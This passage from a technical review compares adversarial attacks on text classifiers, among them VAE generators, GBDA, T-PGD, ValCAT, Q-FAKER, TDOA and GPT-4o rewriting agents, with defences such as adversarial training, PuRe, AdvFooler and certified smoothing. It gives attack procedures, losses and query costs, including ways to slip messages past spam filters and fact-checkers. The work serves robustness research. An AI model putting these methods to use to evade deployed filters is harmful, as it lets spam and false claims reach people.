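The retraining results also conflict with the validity results. About a quarter of the generated reviews were invalid, and Ren and colleagues do not mention removing them before training. A classifier that labelled reviews as people do would therefore agree with the requested labels about 75% of the time. The retrained classifiers agreed over 90% of the time, so unless far more of these reviews were valid than usual, the classifiers had probably learned to recognise patterns in the generator's output. A classifier could get every test item right by detecting those patterns and reversing its earlier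 answer, without getting any better at classifying sentiment.

The best check is to test the classifier on a different attack. Wang and colleagues did this with their category-changing generator and two substitution attacks. They retrained a convolutional classifier on each attack's texts and tested it on 1,000 held-out texts from each attack. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Training data | Ordinary reviews | TextFooler's texts | Genetic attack's texts | Generated rewrites |
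|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 91.9 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 49.3 |
| With TextFooler's texts | 92.7 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 52.7 |
| With the genetic attack's texts | 92.2 | 86.4 | 94.6 | 51.2 |
| With generated rewrites | 92.4 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 92.5 |

The top row shows the effect of retraining by itself. All the test texts had fooled the original classifier, but a retrained one that had seen no attacks labelled about five in six of the substitution texts correctly. About half of the generated rewrites still fooled it. They may exploit a weakness that many classifiers share, or some may have actually changed sentiment, in which case the classifier's label was right and retraining should not change it.

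Training on substitutions improved accuracy on generated rewrites by at most 3.4 percentage points, and training on generated rewrites gave almost no protection against substitutions. Training on either substitution attack did help against the other. A defender who trains on TextFooler's output therefore shouldn't expect much protection against a sentence generator, or vice versa. The generator here is a recurrent encoder and decoder, not a variational autoencoder (VAE), but the same doubt about transfer between types of attack applies to Ren and colleagues' results.

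*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found the same pattern in spam filters. A BERT filter trained only on messages with inserted characters came within 2.3 points of a fully adversarially trained filter on five other attacks of the same class. The gap was 4.0 points on messages with reordered text and 19.8 points on messages with homoglyphs, which are characters that look like ordinary letters but have different codes.

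The largest recent comparison is *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026). It covers retrievers, which find passages for a search query, rerankers, which order those passages, and reward models, which rate chatbot answers. All three give texts a score instead of a class. An attack tries to raise the score of an irrelevant passage or a bad answer, or to raise the score of a good text by inserting an unrelated sentence.

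Inserting such a sentence raised the reranker's score in 21.1% of cases. Training on word swaps chosen using gradients left that rate almost unchanged, at 21.8%, while training on inserted sentences cut it to 0.2%. But training on inserted sentences didn't help the reranker against word swaps proposed by a masked language model, which succeeded on 93.8% of texts before the training and 95.9% after it. The protection transferred better in reward models, where the same training increased the average number of edits these swaps needed from 49 to 74.

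Combining several kinds of training gave the broadest protection. Inserted sentences fooled the combined reranker only 0.3% of the time, and masked-model swaps needed an average of 116 edits instead of 88. The swaps still succeeded on 92.4% of texts, but the attack could make up to 512 edits and try 256 candidates at each step, so the number of edits is more informative than the success rate.

Tamber and colleagues also trained models to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. They describe the gains as limited and left this method out of the combined training. But they tested it against typos, word swaps and inserted sentences, and there is little reason to expect training on ordinary paraphrases to help against those. None of their attacks was a paraphrase, so we still don't know whether such training would stop a sentence-level attack.

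Adding more adversarial texts helps less than these results might suggest. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense*, added one to four adversarial versions of every training sentence in SST-2. Robustness improved at first but levelled off at around three or four versions. Together with the transfer results, this suggests that defenders gain more from a new kind of attack than from more examples of one they already have. The size of that gain is unknown because none of these experiments changes variety while holding the number of texts and their validity constant.

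Fixed test sets also make adversarial training look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can adapt to the new classifier. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes rerunning a word-level attack on a victim classifier that had trained on the attack's output. Success fell only from 85.7% to 66.1% on AG News, and from 98.3% to 80.8% on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for judging entailment. Ren and colleagues don't report the equivalent test, which would be to retrain their generator against the improved classifier.

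### Changing the classifier instead

Other defences need no examples of attacks. Wang, Xiao and colleagues' method, called PuRe, changes the way the classifier represents a text. BERT's last layer produces a vector for each token, and these vectors often share one dominant direction. PuRe finds that direction, v, and removes it from every token's vector:

X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ

Each row of X is the vector of one token. If a text had two tokens with vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the dominant direction would be (1, 0), and removing it would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1). Very common words tend to line up with the dominant direction, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit this predictable structure. The model removes this direction during fine-tuning, so the classifier learns to work without that information.

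AdvFooler, the defence in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, adds a little random noise to the input of every layer each time the classifier processes a text. The noise introduces errors into a word-level attack's ranking of words by importance, so the attack changes some unimportant words.

*Fooling the Textual Fooler* includes these results for a BERT classifier:

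| Texts | Attack | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Queries without / with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 36.8% | 50.1% | 317 / 701 |
| AG News | TextBugger | 35.2% | 50.1% | 352 / 819 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 46.5% | 53.4% | 338 / 753 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 11.9% | 49.1% | 439 / 2,759 |
| IMDB | TextBugger | 9.2% | 42.4% | 500 / 3,261 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 8.9% | 40.7% | 367 / 2,645 |

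The defence needs no training and increased running time by 2.6%. Its developers set the noise so that accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than about one percentage point. It also works alongside adversarial training. A version of BERT trained with perturbed embeddings kept 49.9% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, and adding noise raised this to 63.2%.

The gains are much larger on the long IMDB reviews than on AG News. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested both defences on the even shorter sentences of SST-2, with these accuracies in per cent:

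| Classifier | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.1 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 13.8 |
| BERT with AdvFooler | 90.6 | 11.6 | 39.1 | 17.4 |
| BERT with PuRe | 90.9 | 30.4 | 47.2 | 36.0 |

Noise in the ranking helps less in short sentences, perhaps because an attack that picks the wrong word soon reaches the right one. The two studies also used different attack settings. PuRe did better, but TextFooler still reduced its accuracy by about 60 points. PuRe was also less effective on Qwen2.5, a newer generative model, where it raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing the top three directions instead of one raised accuracy to 13.2%.

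Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested PuRe only against attacks that change words or characters. If PuRe works because rewrites stand out less in a more even space, it might also help against paraphrases, but no measurement supports that.

An attacker can submit the same text several times and average the scores, and 25 repetitions would cut AdvFooler's noise to a fifth. The AdvFooler paper acknowledges that this wasn't tested. The noise also has nothing to disrupt in attacks that don't search, such as Ren and colleagues' trained generator. It did help against an attack guided only by labels, raising the victim's accuracy from 58.3% to between 78.8% and 85.7%, depending on the noise level, when the final label was the majority of five runs.

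### Certificates for word operations

Certificates are a stronger kind of defence, but those from Jia and colleagues covered only a fixed list of synonym swaps. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended certificates to replacing, reordering, inserting and deleting words.

Their method is randomised smoothing. The classifier labels many noisy copies of a text, and the most common label wins. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the text can't overturn the vote. For insertions, part of the noise is Gaussian noise in the word embeddings, and the permitted change to the embeddings is

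R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the shares of the vote for the winning label and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. With σ = 1, R is 1.28 for a vote of 90% to 10% and 0.25 for a vote of 60% to 40%. Each of the other operations has its own kind of noise. Deletion, for example, uses copies with randomly missing words.

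Zhang and colleagues tested LSTM and BERT classifiers on AG News, Amazon reviews and IMDB. With the best noise level for each setting, the classifiers correctly labelled and certified 90.2% of texts, while ordinary classifiers, which provide no certificates, correctly labelled 91.2%. However, the certificates may cover only very small changes to a text, and certified accuracy falls as the permitted change grows, then drops abruptly to zero.

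They also tested the smoothed classifiers on texts that had already fooled ordinary ones. Average certified accuracy was 88.0% for TextFooler's texts, 86.9% for reordered texts, 79.3% for inserted synonyms and 77.1% for both BAE's insertions and an attack that deletes words. These attacks had targeted the ordinary classifiers, so the figures don't show how well an attacker could do by searching for texts that fool the smoothed ones.

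These tests don't cover sentence-level rewriting. Zhang and colleagues focused on word-level attacks and expect their theorems to extend to other kinds. In principle they could, since deletions, insertions and moves can turn any sentence into any other, but rewriting a whole sentence can take many such changes. One of their larger certificates for synonyms would allow every word in a 50-word text to change to any of its four closest synonyms. Turning "Shares fall as oil prices rise" into "Costlier oil drags stocks down" replaces nearly every word and changes the order and length, which would probably exceed any useful limit. A certificate wide enough to cover that rewrite would also cover many sentences with different meanings, which the classifier should label differently.

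## Can other generators do the same work without a variational autoencoder?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) gives an attacker a latent vector to adjust and a decoder that turns each adjusted vector into a new text. Other generators vary their texts through random word choices, changes to a language model's internal vectors, or paraphrasing by a large language model. To learn what fools the victim classifier, some attackers query it directly. Others use a transfer attack, in which they compute gradients on a substitute classifier they have trained for the same task and hope that the resulting texts fool the victim too.

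### Sampling from a distribution over words

Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021), in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, object to attacks like Ren and colleagues' because they squeeze a whole sentence into a single vector. Their own attack, DILMA, uses a BERT-style masked language model that reads the full text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability at each position. Drawing a word at each position produces a rewrite. For each text, the attack works like this:

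1. The program draws a rewrite using Gumbel-softmax, so that gradients can pass through the choice of words.
2. A substitute LSTM classifier estimates the probability C that the rewrite belongs to the correct class. Another network estimates D, the number of word edits between the rewrite and the original.
3. The program computes the loss L = β(1 − D)² − ln(1 − C), where β sets the weight of the edit term.
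4. It adjusts the last layers of the language model to lower this loss, draws more rewrites and repeats.

The first term of the loss is lowest when exactly one word has changed, so it discourages extensive rewriting. The second term falls as the substitute loses confidence in the correct class. One run produces many rewrites, and the program submits the one that fools the substitute with the fewest edits. It then resets the language model to its original weights before starting on the next text.

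The victim model was RoBERTa. On AG News texts that averaged fewer than seven words, DILMA without the edit term reduced accuracy from 95% to 82%, while four word- and character-level attacks left it at 93% or 94%. This somewhat supports Liang and colleagues' view that generators have an advantage on short texts. On SST-2, DILMA reduced accuracy from 94% to 57%, while random sampling from the untuned language model reduced it only to 72%, so the tuning helped.

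The size of these drops is uncertain because the paper gives two accuracies for the victim before the attack. For Rotten Tomatoes, they are 89% and 76%. DILMA's best result on that dataset is also 76% accuracy after the attack, so if the lower figure is right, the attack did not reduce accuracy there.

DILMA's rewrites aren't especially faithful. It changed "flat, misguided comedy" to "witty and misguide good comedy", which turns most of the criticism into praise. When crowd workers labelled altered SST-2 sentences, their majority vote was correct for about 70%, roughly the same as for the competing attacks. DILMA's rewrites of different texts were no more varied than those of the substitution attack PWWS, with about 0.74 distinct two-word sequences per word for both. Fursov and colleagues didn't measure how much several rewrites of the same text differ from one another.

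GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack) learns the word probabilities directly instead of tuning a language model to produce them. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give each text a table of numbers, with a row for each position and a column for each entry in the vocabulary. The original word's entry starts at 12 or 15 and all others at zero. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 entries, the original word therefore starts with a probability of 84% or 99%. Over 100 rounds, the program adjusts the table to lower

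L = margin loss + λ₁ · NLL + λ₂ · (1 − BERTScore)

The first and last terms closely resemble the loss in S2B2-Attack. NLL is the negative log-probability of the text under a language model, so the middle term rewards fluent English. Training again uses Gumbel-softmax.

The attacker can then draw any number of texts from the finished table with very little computation. In the white-box setting, up to 100 draws per text reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 3.5%. In the transfer setting, Guo and colleagues learned the tables on their own GPT-2 classifier and submitted draws to a BERT victim until its label changed. Accuracy fell to 8.8% on AG News after an average of 107 queries, and from 97.3% to 2.6% on Yelp after an average of 43.

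Those results correspond to success rates of 91% and 97%, compared with 81% and 67% for S2B2-Attack on the same datasets. GBDA also needed only the victim's labels, and its rewrites were about as similar to the originals on AG News (0.69 compared with 0.72) and more similar on Yelp (0.83 compared with 0.71). The BERT classifiers were different, so the comparison isn't exact. GBDA's attacker also had a substitute model trained on the victim's own dataset. With a GPT-2 substitute trained on IMDB reviews instead, GBDA still succeeded on 73% of the Yelp reviews.

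GBDA can't fully replace a VAE because it only swaps tokens and draws each one independently. Its samples can differ in many words but not in sentence structure, and it can't make one word's change depend on another's. In a VAE, a single latent vector influences every word, so words can change together.

GBDA also distorts facts. In a story about Turkey's accession talks with the European Union, it changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" and the talks "with Turkey" to talks "with Barcelona". In an entailment example, it changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value". The victim model's prediction changed from contradiction to entailment, which may well be the correct label for the altered text.

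### Perturbing BERT's internal vectors

A slightly shifted word embedding matches no real word, which is why Miyato and colleagues used such shifts only for training. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, found a way to turn the shifted vectors back into text. Their attack, T-PGD, passes them through several of BERT's layers and then uses the output layer that BERT learned for predicting masked words. T-PGD is the closest relative of a VAE attack here, since it encodes a text, moves the encoding and decodes the result:

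1. The program masks one random word and adds a little random noise, δ, to the embeddings.
2. BERT's masked-word layer decodes the result into a candidate text.
3. The program submits the candidate to the victim only if it is new and more similar to the original than every candidate submitted before. The attack ends if the victim mislabels the candidate and the text passes checks for similarity and antonyms.
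4. Otherwise, the program computes the gradient g of a loss on its own fine-tuned BERT and updates the shift: δ ← Proj(δ + α·g/‖g‖).

Here α is the step size, and Proj keeps the size of δ within a fixed limit. The program carries the shifted embeddings into the next step even when the decoded words stay the same, so several steps that are each too small to change a word can together change one.

T-PGD used only the victim's labels and succeeded on 93.6% to 99.3% of texts across three datasets and four victims (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT). Against XLNet on SST-2, it used 211 queries on average and changed 15% of the words. A version with fewer steps succeeded on 89% of texts with about 90 queries.

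When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient in T-PGD with random noise of similar size, success against BERT on SST-2 fell from 97.0% to 47.5%. Guidance made much less difference in S2B2-Attack, where it added 4 percentage points on AG News and 10 on IMDB compared with picking the best candidate. The two comparisons use different baselines, and T-PGD also has a real gradient from its substitute model, while S2B2-Attack estimates one from 20 rewrites.

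T-PGD's loss includes a penalty for failing to reconstruct the original text. Without it, attack success against BERT rose to 100%, but sentence-encoder similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Even with the penalty, many of the altered texts no longer fit their original label. Three judges labelled 92% of original SST-2 sentences correctly, 68% of T-PGD's and 48% of BERT-Attack's. If 68% is typical, T-PGD's success rate against BERT on SST-2 falls from 97% to about 66% when only texts that keep their label are counted.

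Yuan and colleagues also tested GBDA and got worse results than its own paper reports. In their tests, it fooled BERT on 78% of AG News texts and 57% of SST-2 sentences. The difference is another sign of how much these figures depend on the settings.

Each run of T-PGD returns one text. A second run masks another word and draws new noise, so it may return a different text, but the number of tokens stays the same.

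### Filling spans of varying length

*ValCAT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) can replace a phrase with one of a different length because it uses T5, a language model that can fill a single gap with several words. The program measures the importance of every span of one to three words by blanking it out and recording how the victim model's class probabilities change. Starting with the most important span, it uses T5 to generate replacements up to two words longer than the original, as well as new phrases to insert before the span. If no candidate makes the victim model misclassify the text, the program keeps the most damaging one and moves to the next span.

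This is TextFooler's greedy search applied to phrases instead of words. It has no random step, so the attacker gets only one rewrite of a given text, no matter how many times they run it.

ValCAT fooled BERT on 93.1% of Yelp reviews with an average of 673 queries, compared with 79.5% and 449 queries for BERT-Attack. Its texts were also much more fluent, with a perplexity of 82, against 163 for BERT-Attack's and 71 for the originals. On AG News, its success rate was 62.6%. Five people labelled AG News texts, and their majority vote matched the official label for 63% of ValCAT's texts and 65% of the originals. The small difference is only weak evidence that ValCAT's changes preserve the correct label, because the annotators often disagreed with the official labels even on unaltered texts.

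Deng and colleagues argue that attacks on latent representations have less control over text quality. They may be right, but they compared ValCAT only with word- and character-level attacks. ValCAT also makes mistakes, such as changing "The air tasted like molten metal" to "The air tasted nothing like air", which loses the comparison to metal.

The table compares the four attacks. Success rates are for BERT, except for DILMA's, which are for RoBERTa and cover the versions with and without the edit term:

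| Attack | Source of variation | Feedback | Success rate | Average queries | Many rewrites from one run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILMA | Words drawn from a tuned language model | Substitute's gradients | 9–14% on AG News, 39–44% on SST-2 | None during the search | Yes |
| GBDA, transfer | Words drawn from a learned table | Substitute's gradients, victim's labels | 91% on AG News, 97% on Yelp | 107 and 43 | Yes, without limit |
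| T-PGD | Shifted embeddings and a random mask | Substitute's gradients, victim's labels | 94% on AG News, 97% on SST-2 | 211 for XLNet on SST-2 | No |
| ValCAT | Phrases suggested by T5 | Victim's probabilities | 63% on AG News, 93% on Yelp | 673 on Yelp | No |

### Attacks with few or no queries

A service may block someone who sends hundreds of near-identical texts. More recent attacks send fewer queries because they run most of the computation on the attacker's own models.

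Na, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Q-FAKER*, send none at all. Their substitute is GPT-2 with one added layer of about 1,000 parameters, which they train on a different dataset for the same task. The attack keeps the first half of the text and has GPT-2 write the rest. Before each new word, the program shifts GPT-2's internal vectors ten times in the direction that makes the substitute's error larger. It then mixes the shifted and ordinary word probabilities:

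p_mix ∝ p_ordinary^(1−λ) · p_shifted^λ

With λ at 0.97, the shifted model has far more influence. The program draws each word at random, so an attacker could generate many endings, but Na, Choi and Lee test only one.

Q-FAKER succeeded against BERT classifiers on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts in two datasets of sensitive information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% in two spam datasets. Competing attacks limited to 10 queries succeeded on at most 10.0% of texts in any dataset. TextFooler scored zero on all four, which is unsurprising because ranking the words in a short sentence can use up all 10 queries.

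GPT-2 isn't given the second half of the original, so the rewrite is likely to omit any fact that appears only there. Four evaluators still rated preservation of meaning at about 3.8 out of 5, and they correctly labelled 82% of the rewrites in one sensitive-information dataset, compared with 84% of the originals. A rewrite that loses half of a specific message would usually be useless to someone trying to get that message past a filter.

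Large language models used as classifiers present another difficulty, because they can answer with a label that isn't on the list, such as "happy" when the options include "joy". *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an attack called TDOA. The attack submits 50 texts to the victim model, converts each text and its label into a vector, and sorts the vectors into three clusters. It then trains a substitute model to predict the cluster. For each new text, it finds the cluster furthest away in meaning and swaps synonyms to move the text towards it.

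With one query per text, TDOA changed the label on 32.0% to 50.8% of texts, depending on the dataset and victim model (GPT-4o or GPT-4.1). With five candidates and five queries per text, it changed 56.1% to 80.7%. These counts exclude 50 initial queries, which the attacker makes only once. Wang and colleagues count any change of label as a success, so a shift from "very negative" to "negative" counts on the five-level sentiment dataset. Such a shift is easier to cause than a reversal and less useful to an attacker. TDOA substitutes individual words, so its five candidates are lightly edited versions of one sentence.

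RL-ATTACK, from November 2026, spends its queries in advance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, train BERT's masked-word layer to suggest tokens that a particular victim handles badly. The reward for an altered text is

r = α · (fall in the victim's confidence) + (1 − α) · (sentence-encoder similarity)

and the training uses the same kind of policy gradient as AdvExpander. Only about 0.6 million of the model's 109.5 million parameters change. The trained attacker ranks the tokens of a new text by deletion, as TextFooler does, and tries its own suggestions at the top positions.

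Against BERT classifiers for SNLI and MNLI, Chen and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries per text. That count excludes the training queries, in which the attacker repeatedly asks the victim for class probabilities. Like Ren and colleagues' generator, the attack takes so much initial work that it is worthwhile only for many texts. It finds weak points in a classifier efficiently, but it doesn't write paraphrases, and its replacements may not even be words. In the published example, it replaces the full stop after "people" with the letter g, giving "peopleg", and BERT's label changes from entailment to neutral.

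### Rewriting by language-model agents

The most direct replacement for a VAE is a large language model asked to rewrite the text. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, April 2026) describes such an attack on fact-checking systems that search for evidence about a claim and then label it true or false.

One copy of GPT-4o rewrites the claim. The program checks the rewrite with two similarity scores, a GPT-4o judgement of whether the main assertion has changed, and a test of grammar and readability. It also submits the rewrite to the target, which returns only "true" or "false". If any check fails or the target gives the right answer, a second copy of GPT-4o uses the record of earlier attempts to revise the first copy's instructions. The attack allows 10 attempts per claim.

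The experiment used 500 political claims, with these success rates:

| Target | Rewriting only | With revised instructions | Best word- or character-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 35.9% | 40.3% | 2.2% |
| ICL | 20.1% | 30.4% | 3.9% |
| Perplexity | 14.6% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| ClaimBuster | 95.0% | 97.0% | 26.6% |

ClaimBuster is an older system that looks for matching words, and the experiment counted "not enough information" as an error, so a rewrite could succeed just by using different words. The first three rows are more informative. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the attacks in the last column is uneven. Those attacks need class probabilities, so they had to search on a substitute model, while the agents queried the target directly.

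The revised instructions added 2 to 10 percentage points, so most of the success came from GPT-4o's first set of instructions and repeated attempts. The second copy can learn from a yes-or-no answer that a rewrite failed, but not whether it came close to succeeding.

Some successes may not be valid. The rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and often added words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". "The senator reportedly took the money" can be true when "The senator took the money" is false, so a fact-checker that labels the two differently isn't necessarily wrong. Such changes were supposed to be caught by GPT-4o, which also wrote the rewrites. Human annotators helped set the similarity thresholds on 200 other pairs but didn't evaluate the successful rewrites.

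GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models would probably write better paraphrases, but they would also make better fact-checkers, so the success rates could rise or fall.

### What a VAE still offers

GBDA's table, T-PGD's embeddings and GPT-2's internal vectors in Q-FAKER are all continuous, so an attack can search a continuous space without a VAE, even though that space is the usual argument for using one. The VAE's space is much smaller, however. For a text of 20 tokens, GBDA with BERT's vocabulary adjusts 20 × 30,522 = 610,440 numbers and T-PGD adjusts 20 × 768 = 15,360, while the latent vector in the *Optimus* tests had 32 numbers.

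Size matters little to an attacker with a substitute, because one gradient calculation covers every dimension. It matters a great deal to one who has only the victim's scores and must estimate the gradient from samples. If the loss changes linearly and the attacker subtracts the average, n samples in d dimensions give an estimate whose typical cosine with the true gradient is

√(n / (n + d + 1))

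With the 20 samples per round that S2B2-Attack uses, this comes to 0.61 in 32 dimensions and 0.04 in 15,360. The first estimate is roughly in the right direction, while the second is almost random. A compact latent vector is therefore most useful when the attacker can see probabilities but has no good substitute. It also lets the search change sentence structure, which GBDA and T-PGD can't do.

Sampling from a VAE is also fast. Ren and colleagues' generator took 0.014 seconds per text, or about four hours for a million. The agents took 45 to 90 seconds and cost $0.30 to $0.50 per claim, or at least $300,000 for a million claims. But most of that money pays for repeated attempts and checks. At the prices Bethany and colleagues quote, a single paraphrase with 200 tokens of input and 50 of output costs about $0.00175, or $1,750 for a million. Many attackers could afford that, and they could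 avoid the fee by running a model on their own computers.

A VAE also has a known distribution over its latent vectors, usually a standard Gaussian. An attacker can sample from it to generate new texts, or penalise a search that moves into regions where the decoder produces nonsense. But a VAE gives only a lower bound on the probability of a finished text. An ordinary language model such as GPT-2 can calculate the exact probability, so it is better for judging whether a rewrite looks natural.

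### What a VAE costs

The main drawback of a VAE is that it needs training. *Optimus* took days to train on Wikipedia sentences and then needed further training for each new kind of text, while GPT-4o needed only instructions. Training can also end in posterior collapse, where the decoder ignores the latent vector. A large language model can produce different paraphrases without a latent vector by sampling its words.

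The decoders are weaker, too. Ren and colleagues' decoder wrote poor English, and even S2B2-Attack uses GPT-2, a model from 2019. A stronger decoder would improve the grammar, but it wouldn't recover details lost in the latent vector, the bottleneck Fursov and colleagues describe. A language model that paraphrases on request can draw on the whole original text, though it may still change the meaning.

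None of the papers on DILMA, GBDA, T-PGD, ValCAT, Q-FAKER, TDOA or the rewriting agents uses a VAE attack as a baseline, and Moraffah and Liu didn't test S2B2-Attack against any of these generators. The closest to a direct comparison is their 2024 ablation, in which the VAE and paraphrase generators performed about equally when the attacker simply chose the most damaging candidate. The paraphrase generators were much older and weaker than GPT-4o, so the VAE's candidates probably have no advantage over paraphrases from a current language model. Any remaining advantage of the VAE would have to come from the guided search.
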